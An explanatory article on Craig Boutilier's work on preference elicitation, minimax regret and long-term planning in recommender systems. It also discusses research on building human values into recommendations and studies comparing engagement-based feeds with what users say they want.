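# Craig Boutilier on recommender systems, user welfare and human values

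## Who is Craig Boutilier, and what did he bring to recommender research?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, songs or products, for each user. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at Google, has spent most of his career on a problem that underlies such systems, namely how a machine should decide on someone's behalf when it is unsure what that person wants. He argues that most recommender systems optimise the next response of one user at a time, and that this fails users in the long run. He proposes that systems ask people about their preferences, plan over months, and weigh the interests of all users together with those of the creators who supply the items. Much of this rests on ideas he developed before he joined Google.

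Boutilier received his PhD in computer science from the University of Toronto in 1992. He taught at the University of British Columbia from 1991 to 1999, then returned to Toronto as a professor and chaired the computer science department from 2004 to 2010. He co-founded Granata Decision Systems with Tyler Lu and worked there from 2012 to 2015. He joined Google as a Principal Scientist in January 2015 but kept his Toronto post until January 2017, according to *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*, a page he wrote. He is a past editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR). In 2018 he won the Autonomous Agents Research Award, for which ACM SIGAI (2018) cited his work on decision-making under uncertainty, game theory and computational social choice. Google Research's page *Craig Boutilier* lists papers from 2026 on simulated users for testing conversational recommenders.

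### The basic concepts

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a particular person. Recommending would be easy if a system had each user's utility for every item, but it never does, so it has to learn them. One way is preference elicitation, which is choosing questions to ask people so as to learn their utilities well enough to decide for them. In *Research Interests*, an old page about his work, Boutilier calls this "a fundamental bottleneck to the widespread deployment of decision support tools".

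Some decisions repeat, and each one changes the situation for the next. The standard model here is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value in state s is

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

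where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value is the reward now plus the expected value of whatever follows, shrunk by a discount factor γ that is less than 1. In a recommender system the state could describe the user and the action could be the choice of what to show. A video that wins a click today and leaves the viewer bored for a month has a high reward and a low value.

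Boredom is also a latent state, meaning that the system cannot observe it directly and has to infer it from the user's behaviour. An MDP with latent states is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

### Research before Google

Boutilier's own list, *Research Papers available online*, runs from 1989 and starts with logic, including belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change its mind when new information contradicts what it believed. In much of his early work, he looked for compact ways to describe large problems. A problem with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states, too many to write down a probability or a reward for each. A 1996 paper on context-specific independence showed how to shrink a probability model when some variables matter only in certain circumstances. He also worked on factored MDPs, which describe a state by its features instead of giving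 it its own entry, on first-order MDPs, which go further and describe it by objects and the relations between them, and on compact methods for POMDPs. DTGolog, from 2000, is a programming language in which a person writes part of an agent's behaviour and leaves the remaining choices to an MDP solver.

A second body of work deals with decisions among several agents. Boutilier and Caroline Claus studied whether agents that learn separately by reinforcement learning (learning from experience which actions bring the most reward over time) end up coordinating. Other papers cover how agents form coalitions when they are unsure of their partners' abilities, and how bidders can express what they want in auctions for bundles of goods. He also studied how to find good stable matches when people have revealed only part of their preferences. A matching is stable if no two people would both rather leave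 their partners for each other. He and Lu found ways to learn Mallows models from pairwise comparisons. These models treat people's rankings as noisy copies of one central ranking. He also studied social choice functions, which are rules that turn many people's utilities into one collective choice.

Preferences have the same problem of size, and the best-known result here is the CP-net, or conditional preference network. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) starts from the observation that people find it natural to state preferences that hold "all else being equal". For each variable, the user names the other variables that affect their preference about it, then ranks its values for each combination of their values.

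Their simplest example is a dinner with two variables, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, whatever the wine. With fish soup they prefer white wine, and with vegetable soup they prefer red. These three rules rank all four dinners. Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, because of the wine rule for fish soup. Fish soup with red beats vegetable soup with red, because of the soup rule. Vegetable soup with white comes last.

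CP-nets often leave some outcomes unordered, although that doesn't happen in this example. Suppose a tenant prefers a quiet flat to a noisy one and a flat close to work to a distant one. Those two preferences don't determine whether the tenant would prefer a quiet, distant flat to a noisy, close one. A ranking also doesn't show how much worse the second-best option is, so a system needs numerical values for the options to determine whether another question would be worth the user's time.

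### Minimax regret

But people are bad at giving numbers. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, proposed a way to make decisions with very loose ones. Suppose the system knows only that the user's utility function u belongs to some set U. Regret is the utility a person loses compared with the best alternative open to them. The maximum regret of an item x is then the largest loss it could cause under any utility function still possible:

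MR(x) = max [u(x′) − u(x)], over every u in U and every available item x′

The system recommends the item with the smallest maximum regret. It is as if an adversary could see the recommendation and then pick the user's true utility function to make the regret as large as possible.

For example, a user might be choosing among three flats, each scored from 0 to 1 on quiet and on closeness to work. The user's utility for a flat is a weighted average of its two scores, with an unknown weight w on quiet and 1 − w on closeness.

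| Flat | Quiet | Closeness | Utility | Maximum regret, w from 0 to 1 | Maximum regret, w from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | w | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At first w could be anything between 0 and 1. If the system recommends A and the user cares only about closeness, the user gets 0 when B would have given them 1. B carries the same risk if the user doesn't care about closeness at all. C always yields 0.6, so the user can lose at most 0.4, and the system picks C.

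Now the system asks one question, and the user says they prefer A to B, which means w is at least 0.5. The worst case for A is now w = 0.5, where A yields 0.5 and C yields 0.6. A's maximum regret has dropped to 0.1 while C's is still 0.4, so the system switches its recommendation to A.

The system now needs to ask only whether the user prefers A or C. If they prefer A, then w is at least 0.6 and A is the best flat. If they prefer C, then w is between 0.5 and 0.6 and C is the best. Either way, the system can recommend a provably optimal flat without learning w exactly. In the first case, w could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

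Anyone could choose the questions by hand for three flats, but Boutilier and Patrascu's team wanted a method for problems with billions of options. They set up a loop of computing the minimax regret, asking a question and narrowing the set U, which repeats until the regret falls below an acceptable level. Their experiments used questions about whether a utility lies above some figure. The user can answer these by choosing between a sure thing and a gamble, such as getting this car for certain or getting the best car with probability q and the worst car otherwise.

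They compared several ways of choosing the next question. One asks about the most uncertain utility. It has a mathematical guarantee on how fast regret falls, but it did poorly because it wasted questions on combinations that no real product has. The "current solution" strategy asks only about the item the system would recommend now and the rival that would make that recommendation look worst. In the flat example, these are A and C after the first answer. On a simulated car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations, this strategy cut the maximum regret from about 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% in 80 questions, and to almost zero in 160. On a house-buying problem, it cut the maximum regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

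These numbers are impressive for such large problems, but few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car. The paper acknowledges that 160 is a lot for ordinary consumer choices and suggests high-stakes decisions instead. The users were also simulated and answered every question accurately. Real people contradict themselves, and their preferences can shift with the wording of a question. In 2010, Boutilier and Darius Braziunas tested the method with 40 people, who used a system for finding student rental housing. The method also presumes that the system already knows which attributes matter, which is a strong assumption when people care about "soft" attributes such as how funny a film is.

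Another, older objection is that minimax regret breaks a common rule of rational choice, that adding an option nobody picks should not change which of the others is best. In the flats example, the system favours A after the first answer. If a flat D is added with no quiet at all and twice B's closeness, D could beat A by 0.5, while C's worst case stays at 0.4. The system then switches from A to C, even though it never recommends D. Critics also find the criterion too cautious, since it judges each option by its worst case, however unlikely. Boutilier and his co-authors reply that a few good questions shrink the worst case until the caution hardly matters. That reply is fair when the user will answer questions, but much weaker when the user won't.

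Another limit is that a system can reach low regret, and so choose well among today's options, without having learned the user's utilities in full. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) makes this point about Boutilier's method and sets out to learn the utilities themselves, so that they carry over when the options change. In the flat example, suppose the system has established that w is at least 0.6 and has chosen A. A new flat scoring 0.8 on quiet and 0.5 on closeness beats A whenever w is below about 0.71, so the system has to ask the user again. This matters more for recommender systems than for a one-off purchase, because a video platform, for example, gets new items all the time.

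### The Bayesian alternative

Boutilier had earlier worked on a probabilistic approach, in which the system starts with a prior distribution over the utility functions a user might have and updates it after each answer. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, had proposed asking the question with the highest expected value of information. This is the expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus that of the best decision now. A question is worth asking only if this value outweighs the burden of asking it, which includes the user's time and effort.

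Suppose every value of w between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then C has an expected utility of 0.6, and A and B have 0.5 each. If the system asks "A or B?", either answer raises the expected utility of the best flat from 0.6 to 0.75, so the question is worth 0.15. If the user picks A, asking "A or C?" next is worth only 0.01. A Bayesian system would probably stop there. A system that minimises regret might go on, because a loss of 0.1 is still possible.

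Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, found a flaw in judging questions one at a time. When no single answer would change the decision but two or three together would, each question looks worthless and the system asks nothing. He instead modeled the whole conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's utility function. Each question reveals something about that function but carries a penalty, and a recommendation ends the process. The system can then value a question for the later questions it makes useful. Because the possible utility functions form a continuous space, the POMDP is hard to compute, and Boutilier had to approximate its solution.

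Which approach is better depends on the setting. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues argued in 2006 that good priors over utility functions are hard to build, and that some procurement clients wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be missing out on, which a prior doesn't provide. But Bayesian methods can allow for mistaken answers, and a platform with millions of past users has plenty of data for building a prior, so I would guess that Bayesian methods suit recommender systems better. Boutilier's later work at Google includes a 2020 paper with Vendrov, Huang and colleagues on faster ways to compute the value of a question.

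In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) proved a result that covers both approaches. Under fairly general conditions, the best slate to recommend, meaning the set of items a user sees at one time, is also the best single question to ask. The system then doesn't have to choose between showing the items most likely to please the user and showing the items whose selection would teach it the most. The result holds if the value of a slate is the value of its best item and users reliably pick the item they like most.

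The flats illustrate this. With room for two, the best pair to show is A and B, with an expected utility of 0.75, and "A or B?" is also the most informative question. Neither includes C, the best single recommendation, so listing the items with the highest individual scores can make a poor slate. However, the theorem covers only the next question, and its guarantee weakens when people choose carelessly.

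### When the rewards are unknown

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extended minimax regret from single decisions to MDPs in which the system knows how actions change the state but not how much the user values each state and action. Regan and Boutilier call the idea that a learning system can simply observe its reward "a convenient fiction". Rewards reflect what a particular person wants, so someone has to find out what that is.

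The method carries over almost unchanged, with policies in place of items and reward functions in place of utility functions. A policy's maximum regret is the most value it could lose, under any reward function still possible, compared with the best policy for that reward function. The system adopts the policy with the smallest maximum regret and asks about the rewards that most affect the value of that policy and of its strongest alternative.

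Regan and Boutilier compared this with maximin, a more common criterion that picks the policy with the best guaranteed value. Maximin can lead to overly cautious choices. Once the user in the flat example has said they prefer A to B, maximin still picks C, because C guarantees 0.6 and A only 0.5. Yet C could leave the user 0.4 worse off than the best choice would, while A could leave them at most 0.1 worse off.

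The regret method needed fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average to find a provably optimal policy for small random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards. About 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it didn't affect the decision. A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

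These problems are tiny compared with a recommender system, and exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. The paper also raises, but does not resolve, the problem that people answering questions may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. A state can seem good because it is pleasant in itself or because it leads to other good states.

### The 2018 keynote

By July 2018, three and a half years after joining Google, Boutilier was applying these ideas to recommender systems as a whole. In his keynote at a conference on autonomous agents in Stockholm, *Toward User-Centric Recommender Systems* (Boutilier, 2018), he acknowledged that AI had widened people's access to information, entertainment and products. But he argued that recommender systems were still limited in their ability to personalise and to "engage users in meaningful ways", and that researchers poorly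 understood how these systems affect users' behaviour over the long term.

He proposed using preference elicitation, reinforcement learning and models of latent state. He also added behavioural economics, which his earlier work on elicitation had mostly set aside by assuming that people answer consistently. The published abstract is one page long, contains no experiments and doesn't define a good long-term outcome for a user.

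## How can a recommender serve what people value and not only what they click?

Four years after the keynote, Boutilier and 20 co-authors set out what a good outcome for users might include. In their paper, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), they asked how recommenders could serve the values of their users and of society. The group worked at Google, Meta, Spotify, the BBC, several universities and a number of non-profits, in fields ranging from computer science to law and psychology. The claims are the whole group's, but the paper draws in places on Boutilier's own research on preference elicitation, slates, long-term planning and users' total welfare.

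"Building Human Values into Recommender Systems" defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a phrase from design research. It defines alignment as getting AI systems to carry out the intentions of their designers and users, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. Engagement is the set of actions users take in the normal course of using a platform, such as clicking, watching and sharing, that people expect to go along with value to the user, the platform or someone else. On this definition, engagement is only fallible evidence of value.

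The authors compiled a list of values by merging four earlier lists, including a survey of AI ethics documents and a large user study by the BBC. They then consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. About 40 people from these organisations rated the values in a survey and discussed them at a workshop. Of the 29 who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities, according to the journal version, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023). Almost all the participants were based in the US, so the authors added ideas from elsewhere, such as African traditions that emphasise the bonds among people.

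The final list has 32 values under six themes, from privacy and mental health to entertainment and environmental sustainability. The list is unranked, and many of the values conflict. If users can say anything they like, for example, others may feel threatened. The list helps designers see what to consider, but they still have to decide what to do.

### From a value to a ranking

The paper's main example is a news recommender whose operator wants users to understand political perspectives other than their own. Companies publish little about how they make such changes, so Stray and colleagues relied on the experience of co-authors who had worked on large platforms. They describe the process in seven steps.

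1. The team researches what could go wrong. Some people reject opposing views more firmly after seeing them, so the team tests for this with users.
2. It develops a metric. Human raters judge whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, and the team trains a model to predict their judgements.
3. It compares designs. It could put related articles from other viewpoints under each story, or it could change the ranking. In the example it changes the ranking.
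4. It builds the change. Many recommenders score each item separately, but diversity is a property of a whole set of articles, so the system has to score lists, which takes more computation.
5. It tests the change on past data and then on small groups of users. If engagement falls, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it.
6. It sets guardrails, such as a limit on how far later product changes may reduce diversity.
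7. It keeps monitoring the metric and also the real goal, for instance by surveying users about their hostility to the other party.

The plan assumes that users currently see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The authors call both assumptions uncertain. If the second is wrong, a team could complete the first six steps and raise its metric without making its users any more tolerant.

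The fifth step also requires hard choices, such as deciding whether a change is an improvement if it leads people to view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction. The authors suggest that utility elicitation, including Boutilier's work on it, could help designers make such judgements consistently, but they add that recommender designers rarely use it.

### What platforms can measure

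A platform has three main sources of data about what its users value. Behaviour is by far the most plentiful, but it is hard to interpret. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how much they enjoy what they read. People also click out of habit, or because they don't know of anything better.

Platforms can use surveys to ask users directly what they value. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks people to rate past recommendations. But only a tiny fraction of users answer, the wording affects the results, and some people give the answer that makes them look good. Human ratings are the third source. They usually come from paid raters, but professionals can also provide them. Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, rate each story's importance, public service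 value and lifespan. These ratings are expensive, and raters often disagree.

One way to combine these sources is to train a model on users who answered a survey, so that it can predict other users' answers from their behaviour. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of clicking on video A and a 12% chance of clicking on video B. The model predicts a 30% chance that the user would call A worth their time after watching it, and an 80% chance for B. Ranking by clicks puts A first, but ranking by the chance that the user both clicks on a video and finds it worth their time puts B first, because that chance is 9.6% for B and 6% for A.

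Stray and colleagues see predicting users' survey answers as a promising way to align recommenders with values. They say the practice is common in industry, but they found essentially no public research on it. They warn that the predictions are only proxies, which platforms must keep checking against new survey answers.

Such a proxy is likely to drift from what people value. A ranking system picks the items with the highest predicted scores, so it picks a disproportionate number that the model overrates. Creators may also learn what earns a high score and make more of it, whether or not viewers benefit. The authors compare this to teachers who "teach to the test" once exam results have consequences, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

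A deeper problem is that some values may not show up in behaviour at all. The authors think on-platform behaviour alone is unlikely to reveal well-being. If a user behaves the same way on an evening they enjoy and on one they later regret, a model whose only input is behaviour can't distinguish the two, however many survey answers it is trained on.

### Does engagement miss what users value?

The best direct test comes from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random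 order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement ranking selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). These tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17). Users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets (by 0.18), but across all tweets they slightly preferred the engagement ranking's choices (by 0.06).

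Ranking by engagement didn't give users what they said they wanted from political content, but for the feed as a whole it did slightly better than showing the latest tweets. That is a weak result for a ranking that, in Twitter's own experiments, made people spend more time on the platform.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets out of about 20 that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving users more content from their own side. Nobody used either feed, and about half of the available tweets had been chosen by engagement ranking, whereas a real platform could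 choose from far more tweets.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people about their values in general, using a psychological theory that describes 19 basic values, such as achievement and caring. A language model labelled the values in each post, users set the weight of each value, and the system re-ranked their own Twitter feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the value-based feed from the original, although this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

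The new order was almost unrelated to the original, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A random shuffle would also score about 0, so the blind comparison is stronger evidence that the method works. That comparison shows that people can recognise their stated values in a feed, but it doesn't test whether they are better off after using the feed for a month.

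In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers for six months around the 2024 US election. Participants got either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another also moved down toxic posts. The other three showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible and ideologically diverse sources.

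Across the five together, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is roughly how much the gap has grown every two and a half years in the US, on average, over recent decades. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The trial found no effect on well-being or news knowledge, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

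These results give some support to the assumption behind the seven-step example. The feed that added diverse news was one of only two that reduced polarisation significantly when the researchers analysed each feed separately. The effects might be larger if platforms made the changes themselves, since the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. But the researchers chose these goals for the good of society, and the average user seems to have enjoyed the result a little less, so users would not necessarily choose a feed that serves a social value.

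### Letting users say what they want

A platform could also let users steer their own recommendations. Many platforms already offer controls, but Stray and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, report that most controls are used by no more than a few percent of users. In one study they cite, people were more satisfied when they had controls, even though the controls had random effects. Users might find it easier to say what they want in ordinary words, such as "something funnier", but the system then has to work out what "funnier" means.

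In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022), Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, including Boutilier, proposed a way to do this. A soft attribute is a quality, such as "funny" or "violent", that has no official definition and people judge differently. Boutilier's earlier elicitation methods could not handle such attributes.

The method starts with an ordinary recommender trained only on ratings. The recommender gives every user and every film an embedding, a list of numbers that places them in a common space. It predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the matching numbers in their two lists and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean. Göpfert and colleagues reasoned that if funniness matters to many people's ratings, the recommender will still have learned something about it,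 and films should get funnier along some direction in the space.

They find that direction from tags that users have added to films. Films that a user tagged "funny" are positive examples, and films that the same user tagged with other words are negative ones. The system looks for a list of numbers c, called a concept activation vector, that gives the positive examples higher scores. If x is a film's embedding, its score is the dot product c · x. For each pair in which a user tagged film i as funny and did not tag film j that way, the training penalty is

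log(1 + exp(−c · (xᵢ − xⱼ)))

which is large when the wrong film scores higher and close to zero when the right film is well ahead. Training picks the c with the smallest total penalty, plus a small term that keeps its numbers from growing too large.

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, c is (1, −0.2), and a user's embedding is (0.2, 0.9). The user asks for something funnier. A simple way to respond is to add half of c to the user's embedding, which becomes (0.7, 0.8).

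| Film | Embedding | Funniness | Predicted liking before | Predicted liking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slapstick comedy | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Political satire | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| War drama | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The slapstick comedy overtakes the war drama, but the satire stays on top because it also fits the user's existing taste.

A straight direction implies that a user wants either as much violence as possible or as little, which doesn't fit someone who likes moderately violent films. The researchers therefore also looked for directions in the inner layers of the neural network that produces the embeddings, which allows for such preferences.

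People can disagree about a word such as "funny" in two ways. They may agree on which of two films is funnier but disagree on how funny a film must be to deserve the tag. The training method handles this by comparing only films tagged by the same user, and the system can then estimate each user's threshold. They may also use the word for different things, such as slapstick and dry satire. In that case the system splits users into groups, learns a direction for each group, and moves each user to the group whose direction best explains their tags. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing, and adds groups only while they noticeably improve the fit.

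The researchers tested this on simulated data and on MovieLens, a public dataset with 20 million film ratings. To create words with known multiple meanings, they merged existing tags, for example by relabelling "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" as "funny". They also added a tag for whether a film came out in an odd-numbered year, which shouldn't affect anyone's taste. The table shows how often one version of the method ordered a tagged and an untagged film correctly; guessing would score about 0.5.

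| Tag | One meaning for everyone | Separate meanings for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tag with three meanings | 0.615 | 0.922 |
| "Funny", merged from three tags | 0.705 | 0.874 |
| Odd-numbered release year | 0.505 | 0.593 |

In the last row, splitting users into groups raised the score by 0.09 even for a tag with no connection to taste, so some of the gain in the other rows probably comes from overfitting too. But the gains for the words with several real meanings are much larger.

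A harder test used 100 people who had compared films directly on 60 attributes. Directions learned from these comparisons had a correlation of 0.52 with the judgements of people left out of the training, and 0.67 when groups could have separate meanings for an attribute. Directions learned from MovieLens tags had lower correlations, 0.20 and 0.39. The 0.39 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers assigned each person to whichever meaning best fitted the test comparisons. They also report that the method improves recommendations when simulated users ask for "more funny" or "less violent" films.

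### Modelling one person's taste

Boutilier's group has since applied similar ideas to AI systems that generate images. PASTA, the system in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), works with the user over several turns and expands their prompts to reflect the preferences it has learned so far. The researchers collected real sessions, used them to model how users value and choose images, and then simulated more users with that model for training. Human evaluators were significantly more satisfied with the trained system.

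This approach is worthwhile only if people's tastes differ enough for a model of one person to beat a model of the average. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), the personalised model was 66.3% accurate at predicting which of two images a given user would prefer, compared with 64.3% for a strong model of average taste. The gain is small, so average taste may already account for much of what a system can predict about images. The gain could be larger in areas where people disagree more, such as politics or humour.

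### Who chooses the values?

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, platforms would still choose which values to promote and how to measure them. The seven-step example begins after the operator has made that choice. Six of the 2022 paper's 21 authors worked at Google, Meta or Spotify, so the objection also applies to the paper's perspective.

Stray and colleagues argue that no method can derive values purely from users' preferences, because someone must first decide what people vote on and whose votes count. They propose involving the people affected in choosing the metrics, for instance through juries of users or citizens' assemblies. They cite a service that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks, where representatives of each group helped design the ranking.

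Regulation is another way to limit a platform's discretion. According to Stray and colleagues in the journal version, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess certain risks every year. But the Act deals only with harms, and mostly after a company has built its system.

A video platform with a billion users cannot bring everyone affected into one room, as a food charity can. It would have to choose a few people to represent the rest, then decide whether to commit to following their decision even when it costs the company money. The authors list as an open problem that there is no agreed process for choosing values and settling conflicts among them, and they describe juries and similar methods as "not well developed".

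## How can a recommender plan for a user's benefit over months?

A recommender is myopic if it optimises only the user's immediate response to the next recommendation. Such a recommender might fail users even if the platform had decided which values to serve and could measure them well, because each recommendation could look good on its own while the user's satisfaction slowly fell.

*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi, Boutilier and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model of two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is immediately appealing but lowers the user's satisfaction with the system over time, while "kale" is less appealing but raises it. Satisfaction is a latent state, meaning the recommender can't observe it directly.

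In the model, a score p sums up the user's past recommendations. At each step the old score shrinks by a tenth, then rises by 1 if the system recommends kale or falls by 1 if it recommends chocolate. Satisfaction s lies between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25p))

In one of the paper's experiments, average engagement is 8s for chocolate and 2s for kale. Chocolate always gets four times as much immediate engagement as kale, so a myopic system recommends only chocolate. With these settings, four simple policies produce the following long-run averages.

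| Policy | Satisfaction | Engagement per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Always chocolate | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Always kale | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| Alternate | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| Two kale, then one chocolate | 0.70 | 2.86 |

The myopic policy starts well, since a new user with a satisfaction of 0.5 gives the first chocolate an engagement of 4, but it ends up with the lowest engagement and the lowest satisfaction. Even a system that planned perfectly for long-run engagement would not leave the user as satisfied as possible. It would reject the all-kale policy because recommending some chocolate increases long-run engagement, even though it lowers the user's satisfaction.

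Real users seem to change slowly. Mladenov and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hohnhold and colleagues, in which the quality and number of ads changed, over months, how readily people clicked, and a 2018 study of YouTube by Wilhelm and colleagues, in which more diverse recommendations had slow, lasting effects on engagement. Both findings concern behaviour, and the idea that satisfaction drives such changes is a hypothesis.

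### SlateQ

Reinforcement learning is the natural tool for planning ahead, but it is hard to use when a system recommends a slate, which is a set of items shown together. From 1,000 candidate videos, a system can form about 2.6 × 10²³ slates of ten, far too many to try. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, including Boutilier, 2019) proposes a method called SlateQ, which learns a long-term value for each item and calculates the value of a slate from those.

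SlateQ relies on two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from a slate, and only the picked item affects what follows, both the engagement and the user's next state. The long-term value of showing slate A to a user in state s is then

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q(s, i)

where the sum runs over the items in the slate and the option of picking nothing. P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i. Q(s, i) is the item's long-term value once picked, which consists of the immediate engagement plus the discounted value of everything that follows.

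For example, suppose a recommender can show two of three items. X has an appeal of 3 and a long-term value of 1, Y has an appeal of 1 and a value of 4, and Z has an appeal of 1 and a value of 2. The user picks one of the items shown, or nothing, with probability proportional to appeal. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0.

| Slate | Chance that the user picks something | Long-term value |
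|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 80% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4 |
| X and Z | 80% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Y and Z | 67% | ⅓ × 4 + ⅓ × 2 = 2.0 |

A system that maximised clicks would always include X. The best slate leaves X out, because X mostly draws the user away from Y.

The system learns the item values from experience. When a user picks item i, the system records the engagement r and the slate A′ that it shows next, in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, i) towards

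r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) Q(s′, j)

In this way, an item gains credit if it leaves the user in a state where later slates do well.

The system must also find the best slate quickly. Ie and colleagues show how to do this exactly with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. A faster shortcut multiplies each item's appeal by its value and picks the items with the highest scores. In the example, X scores 3, Y scores 4 and Z scores 2, so the shortcut wrongly picks X and Y.

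SlateQ's assumptions suit a video homepage, where people watch one video at a time, but fit a feed of short posts less well, because people read many posts without clicking on any. Even on a video site, as Ie and colleagues acknowledge, a thumbnail that nobody clicks can arouse curiosity. It could also annoy people.

The researchers first tested SlateQ on simulated users, who could see an item's topic before choosing it but not its quality. Six of the 20 topics were of above-average quality, and the other 14 were below average. Users had limited time, and better items used up less of it, so good recommendations made sessions longer. The recommender chose three items out of ten at each step.

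| Recommender | Engagement per session | Average quality of items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SlateQ with the shortcut | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ with exact optimisation | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best version of SlateQ improved on random recommendations by about twice as much as the myopic system did. In another run, a standard method that treated each of 1,140 possible slates as a separate action gained 3.6 over random, compared with 10.1 for SlateQ, and took about six times as long to train. SlateQ also kept its lead over the myopic system when simulated users scanned the list from top to bottom, although its model of choice did not account for this behavior. However, the researchers had designed the simulation so that quality would prolong sessions. The results therefore show that SlateQ can find the benefits of planning where they exist, but not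 that they exist on a real platform.

The live test on YouTube is therefore more important. For three weeks, a small share of users saw a homepage ranked with SlateQ's estimates of long-term engagement. The control group got YouTube's highly optimised existing system, which used estimates of immediate engagement. Both models had the same inputs and network structure. YouTube had on the order of a billion users and 100 million videos, so the team used a simple version of SlateQ with the shortcut. The SlateQ group spent more time engaged per session, and the increase was consistent and statistically significant.

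This test measured engagement, not welfare. Longer sessions could mean people found better videos or found it harder to stop. Three weeks is also short if satisfaction takes months to change.

### When satisfaction changes slowly

A planner has to learn which recommendations do lasting good, but the effect of any single one is tiny. Mladenov and colleagues note that a recommendation policy may influence a user's latent state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. The system can only roughly estimate how satisfied the user is. If two actions differ less in long-term value than the error in its estimates, the system can easily choose the wrong one and may repeat that mistake thousands of times.

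Their solution, advantage amplification, is to make the system hold a strategy for several steps. In the chocolate-and-kale model, take a new user with p = 0. Recommending kale once instead of chocolate makes a difference of 0.12 to the user's satisfaction. Doing so five times in a row makes a difference of 0.47. If the system's estimates of satisfaction are typically off by 0.2, that error could easily hide the first difference but probably not the second.

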